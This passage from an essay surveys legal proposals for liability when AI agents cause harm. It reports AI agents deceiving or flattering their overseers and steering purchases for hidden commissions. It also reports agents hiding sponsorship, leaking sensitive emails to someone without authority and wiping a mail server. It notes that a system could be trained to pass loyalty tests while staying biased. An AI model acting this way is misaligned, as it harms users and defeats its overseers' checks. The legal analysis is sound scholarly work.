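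They also consider systems in which one AI agent, called an orchestrator, divides a job among several others. If the travel company's assistant sent all refunds to a second AI agent run by a payments firm, the travel company could be liable for choosing the assistant carelessly. Its liability for the assistant's choice of the second agent would more likely depend on whether it had supervised the assistant properly. Supervision is difficult because a model may flatter or deceive the person checking its work, so a sensible company might give the assistant a short list of approved agents instead of reviewing each choice.

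Gabison and Xian give a reason to consider the provider's liability as well. A user may be unable to detect a defect in an AI agent, or to correct it once found, so the provider can often prevent accidents at lower cost. Providers object that they cannot predict how customers will use their systems and so cannot estimate the risk. Providers and customers could divide that risk by contract, but Gabison and Xian think legislators and courts first need to establish who is liable when there is no contract.

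Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for focusing on harm to the principal when agency law also protects outsiders. They also doubt that engineers can build a system from a principle as broad as inclusivity, which does not settle whose interests should prevail. If a traveller wants a refund and the hotel wants to keep the payment, the assistant needs a more specific rule. Desai and Riedl put more trust in existing controls on online commerce, such as passwords, spending limits and reversible card payments.

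Those controls would not have prevented the wrongful cancellations, because the assistant was using the travel company's own valid account. A legislature could also use the general principles in Kolt's approach to decide which records companies must keep and which decisions need a human's approval, so the approach does not depend on turning those principles directly into software.

### Requiring loyalty to the user

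Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a shopper who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and $450 and buys it at $450, because the company that supplies the AI agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper stays within her budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

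Companies often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In their later article, Desai and Riedl propose adding loyalty to the user and disclosure to outsiders that they are dealing with an AI agent. They point to the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave that has since been revised. That version ranked the deploying company's instructions above the user's. In one of its examples, a shop's assistant declined to sell a competitor's product and offered to describe the shop's own. Desai and Riedl conclude that such an AI agent would legally be the shop's agent, not the customer's.

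Cheong and colleagues cite evidence of this problem from a 2026 study of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Worse, models also hid the sponsorship from users or promoted payday loans when their system prompts told them to.

Desai and Riedl present loyalty as "soft law", a standard for training models that the government does not directly enforce. A legislature could go further and make the supplier of an AI agent owe its user loyalty and care. The shopper could then recover her $25, and the supplier might have to give up its secret commission. If a million shoppers had each overpaid by $25, the total would be $25 million, but hardly any of them would have found it worth suing alone.

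An enforceable duty of loyalty would do little for the travellers. The booking assistant works for the travel company, so customers cannot expect its loyalty any more than they could expect a clerk's. The duty would matter if a traveller had her own AI agent, supplied by another company, to deal with the assistant. Even then, cancelling a room by mistake is careless rather than disloyal, so she would need to rely on the duty of care.

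Complete loyalty to the user could also be dangerous. Cheong and colleagues warn that an AI agent loyal only to its user might ignore its provider's safeguards. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) calls such an agent an "AI henchman" and proposes imposing legal duties on AI agents themselves. But the duty of loyalty has never required a human agent to obey an unlawful order. Desai and Riedl likewise want to prevent conflicts of interest while keeping protections for other people. A rule could let a provider override the user to prevent a crime, but not to earn a commission.

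Desai and Riedl also suggest that legislators could protect companies from liability if their systems pass rigorous tests. Such tests could make loyalty easier to prove. For example, an investigator could offer an AI agent the same product at two prices and see which it bought. But a company might train its system to pass the test while leaving it biased in other situations. If a system that had passed then harmed someone, the protection from liability would also leave that person without compensation.

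### The risk of a new liability shield

Desai and Riedl oppose treating software as a legal agent because they expect companies to use the idea to limit their liability. They see Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements as an early example. A vendor could go further and set up each AI agent as a separate legal person with its own small fund. If the booking assistant's fund held $50,000 and the travellers could claim only from that, they would be $950,000 short.

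The warning applies more to proposals for legal personhood than to Lior's proposal, which makes the human or company behind the software pay. It also matters less in California, where AB 316 prevents companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy. Even so, a judge who reads that software is an "agent" may forget that the word was only a comparison.

Other scholars also reject personhood as unnecessary. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan traces nonhuman legal persons from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All acted through human officeholders whom courts could find, question, punish and replace, but an AI agent may have no such person behind it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts can achieve the practical aims of personhood without giving an AI system any legal status, by attributing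 its conduct to someone else. Courts would use a list of factors to decide when to treat that conduct as intentional.

### When no single company fills the agent's role

Cheong and colleagues conclude that no single company fills the role of the user's agent, because several companies share control of an AI agent. The user also has no contract with most of these companies.

They add that AI agents cannot reliably perform an agent's duties. They cite Shapira and colleagues (2026), who report that AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive information after someone without authority made the request sound urgent, and that another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. It is also difficult to decide what counts as careful work. A court can judge a lawyer against professional rules and earlier malpractice cases, but a high score on a software benchmark does not establish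 how a competent AI agent should handle someone's hotel booking.

Cheong and colleagues propose that statutes divide duties among the companies, as the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does for investment advisers and the EU AI Act does for AI. After an accident, courts could impose strict liability for certain kinds of harm and require companies that hold the relevant evidence to prove they were not at fault. This goes further than *Summers v. Tice*, which helped a claimant only because both hunters had been careless.

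Under such a rule, the travellers would prove that the assistant had wrongly cancelled their rooms. The vendor might then have to produce logs showing that its harness had not repeated a command, and the developer might have to produce its tests of how the model read dates. A company that deleted its records could lose for lack of evidence, even if its component worked properly. This would be harsh on a small fine-tuner, but it would give every company a strong reason to keep records. Cheong and colleagues want those records to show who shaped the system at each stage, and when a provider's rules overrode the user's wishes.

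Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, agrees that agency law lacks adequate tools to deal with companies that secretly influence an AI agent, which Stocker and Lehr also call shadow principals. But she would adapt the law rather than abandon it. One existing rule might be useful. An agent who makes a contract without revealing that it has a principal is itself bound by the contract. Similarly, a vendor that secretly took money from a hotel chain to influence the booking assistant could be held responsible for the resulting purchases.

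Divided control is also a weaker objection to treating companies as agents than to treating software as an agent. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that human agency relationships often involve organisations and subagents, and that the law examines each pair in the chain separately. A lawyer remains her client's agent when she relies on a legal database whose design she cannot control. A hiring-software vendor could likewise be an employer's agent, as Chang argues, even if another company trained the model in the vendor's product.

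### Adjusting tort law for developers and deployers

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) treats AI as mostly like other products. Courts have dealt with uncertainty before, for example in medical malpractice cases where nobody may know whether proper treatment would have cured the patient. Herbosch therefore doubts the common scholarly claim that AI's unpredictability makes existing law unworkable. The proposal is to keep ordinary tort law but change it where AI differs most from other products, namely when a system is very complex or opaque, or when much of its benefit goes to people who would not be liable.

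One proposal would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American courts distinguish manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design, from design defects, which affect every unit. A seller is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. If a few hundred of the fine-tuner's 100,000 booking conversations contained mistaken cancellations, those conversations would resemble a bad batch of steel used in a physical product.

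The comparison works less well for missing data. If a developer chose to leave out an uncommon date format, its model may have turned out exactly as intended, so the gap looks more like a design defect. A court would need to know what the developer had planned, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

Herbosch also argues that liability rules must account for how much control the victim had. A driver who chooses an autonomous car has more control than a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved. By the same reasoning, the dialysis patient has a stronger case for protection than the hospital, which chose the transport assistant and could negotiate with its vendor. Both the developer and the hospital might answer to her.

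Modest reform would keep rules that judges already understand and spare legislators from having to define AI for a new liability system. But the patient would still have to identify a defect and show that it caused her injury, which could cost more than many victims can afford.

### Channelling liability to one company

A legislature could avoid most of these arguments by naming one company that must pay, whoever was at fault. Lawyers call this channelling. The Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of Western Europe, makes the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for nuclear accidents and generally bars victims from suing the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. The operator must have insurance or other financial security. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 leaves suppliers legally liable but extends the operator's insurance to cover them.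 If the damages from an accident exceed that insurance, the operators of other large reactors contribute.

Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes a similar system for the developers of the most advanced AI models. They would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses, and would have to insure against that liability. Insurers would then have a reason to study the risks and press developers to reduce them.

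For ordinary losses such as the wrongful cancellations, the choice of company is less obvious. Customers can easily identify the travel company, and compulsory insurance would cover claims it couldn't afford, but the travel company cannot correct the model. The developer can, but it would also have to pay when a travel company told its assistant to "clear unconfirmed bookings" and let the assistant act without checks. The vendor may be the best compromise, because it chooses the model, writes the harness and sees the logs. However, there would be no vendor to hold liable when a deployer built its own assistant from open weights.

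Insurance would also be difficult to provide. Suppose 100 deployers use the same model, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of facing $1 million in claims. The expected total is $1 million a year, whichever company buys the insurance. If the failures were independent, the chance of more than five failures in a year would be less than one in a thousand. But if the model were faulty, all 100 deployers could face claims at once, for a total of $100 million. Some insurers already exclude AI from their policies, so a government might have to require a shared fund or provide some of the cover itself.

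The main risk of channelling liability to one company is that the others stop taking care. If only the developer could be liable, a vendor would save nothing by fixing a harness that repeated commands. Channelling therefore conflicts with the economic argument that each company able to reduce the harm needs to bear some of its cost. A legislature could instead require the named company to pay victims first and then let it recover from any careless supplier. The Paris Convention mostly allows such recovery only where a contract provides for it or against a person who intended the damage, but AI legislation would not have to copy that limit.

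### How the proposals compare

The table compares how each proposal would affect someone injured by an AI product and the companies upstream.

| Proposal | Compensation | Ease of proof | Effect on upstream safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat software as an employee | Good if the company in control can pay | No need to prove that company careless, but control may be disputed | Weak unless the developer counts as a principal |
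| Hold companies to objective standards | Depends on finding a careless company that can pay | No need to prove intention, but carelessness still requires evidence | Direct, because developers owe a duty of care |
| Use agency law as a guide | Depends on the rules that follow from it | Better if companies must keep records | Indirect |
| Require loyalty to the user | Useful for hidden commissions, less so for mistakes | Tests could reveal a bias | Could change how developers train models |
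| Divide duties by role and shift the burden of proof | Good if the companies can pay | Much easier for the victim | Strong reason to test and keep records |
| Adjust existing tort law | Mainly for physical injury and property damage | Somewhat easier for faulty training data | Strongest for defects that started upstream |
| Channel liability, with compulsory insurance | Most reliable, up to the insured limit | Easiest | Depends on which company must pay and whom it can recover from |

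Channelling does the most to get victims paid, but it does not necessarily put more pressure on the developer. Suppose the travel company must carry insurance for the full $1 million, and its insurer can recover from the others according to their share of the fault. The travellers receive the full amount. The insurer then collects $200,000 from the vendor and $100,000 from the developer, but nothing from the insolvent fine-tuner, so it bears the remaining $700,000. This gives the insurer good reason to check whether a deployer's suppliers can pay for their mistakes before it sells another policy. But the developer still pays only $100,000, as it would under ordinary several liability.

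Combining channelling with the burden of proof that Cheong and colleagues propose would put more pressure on developers. The insurer could demand the developer's test results, and if there were none, a court could hold that against the developer. An insurer with hundreds of similar claims would also be better placed than a single traveller to notice that they all involved the same model.

The legislature would still need to decide whether to cover purely financial loss. If it did not, the travellers would still depend on the travel company's contract and whatever money the company had left.
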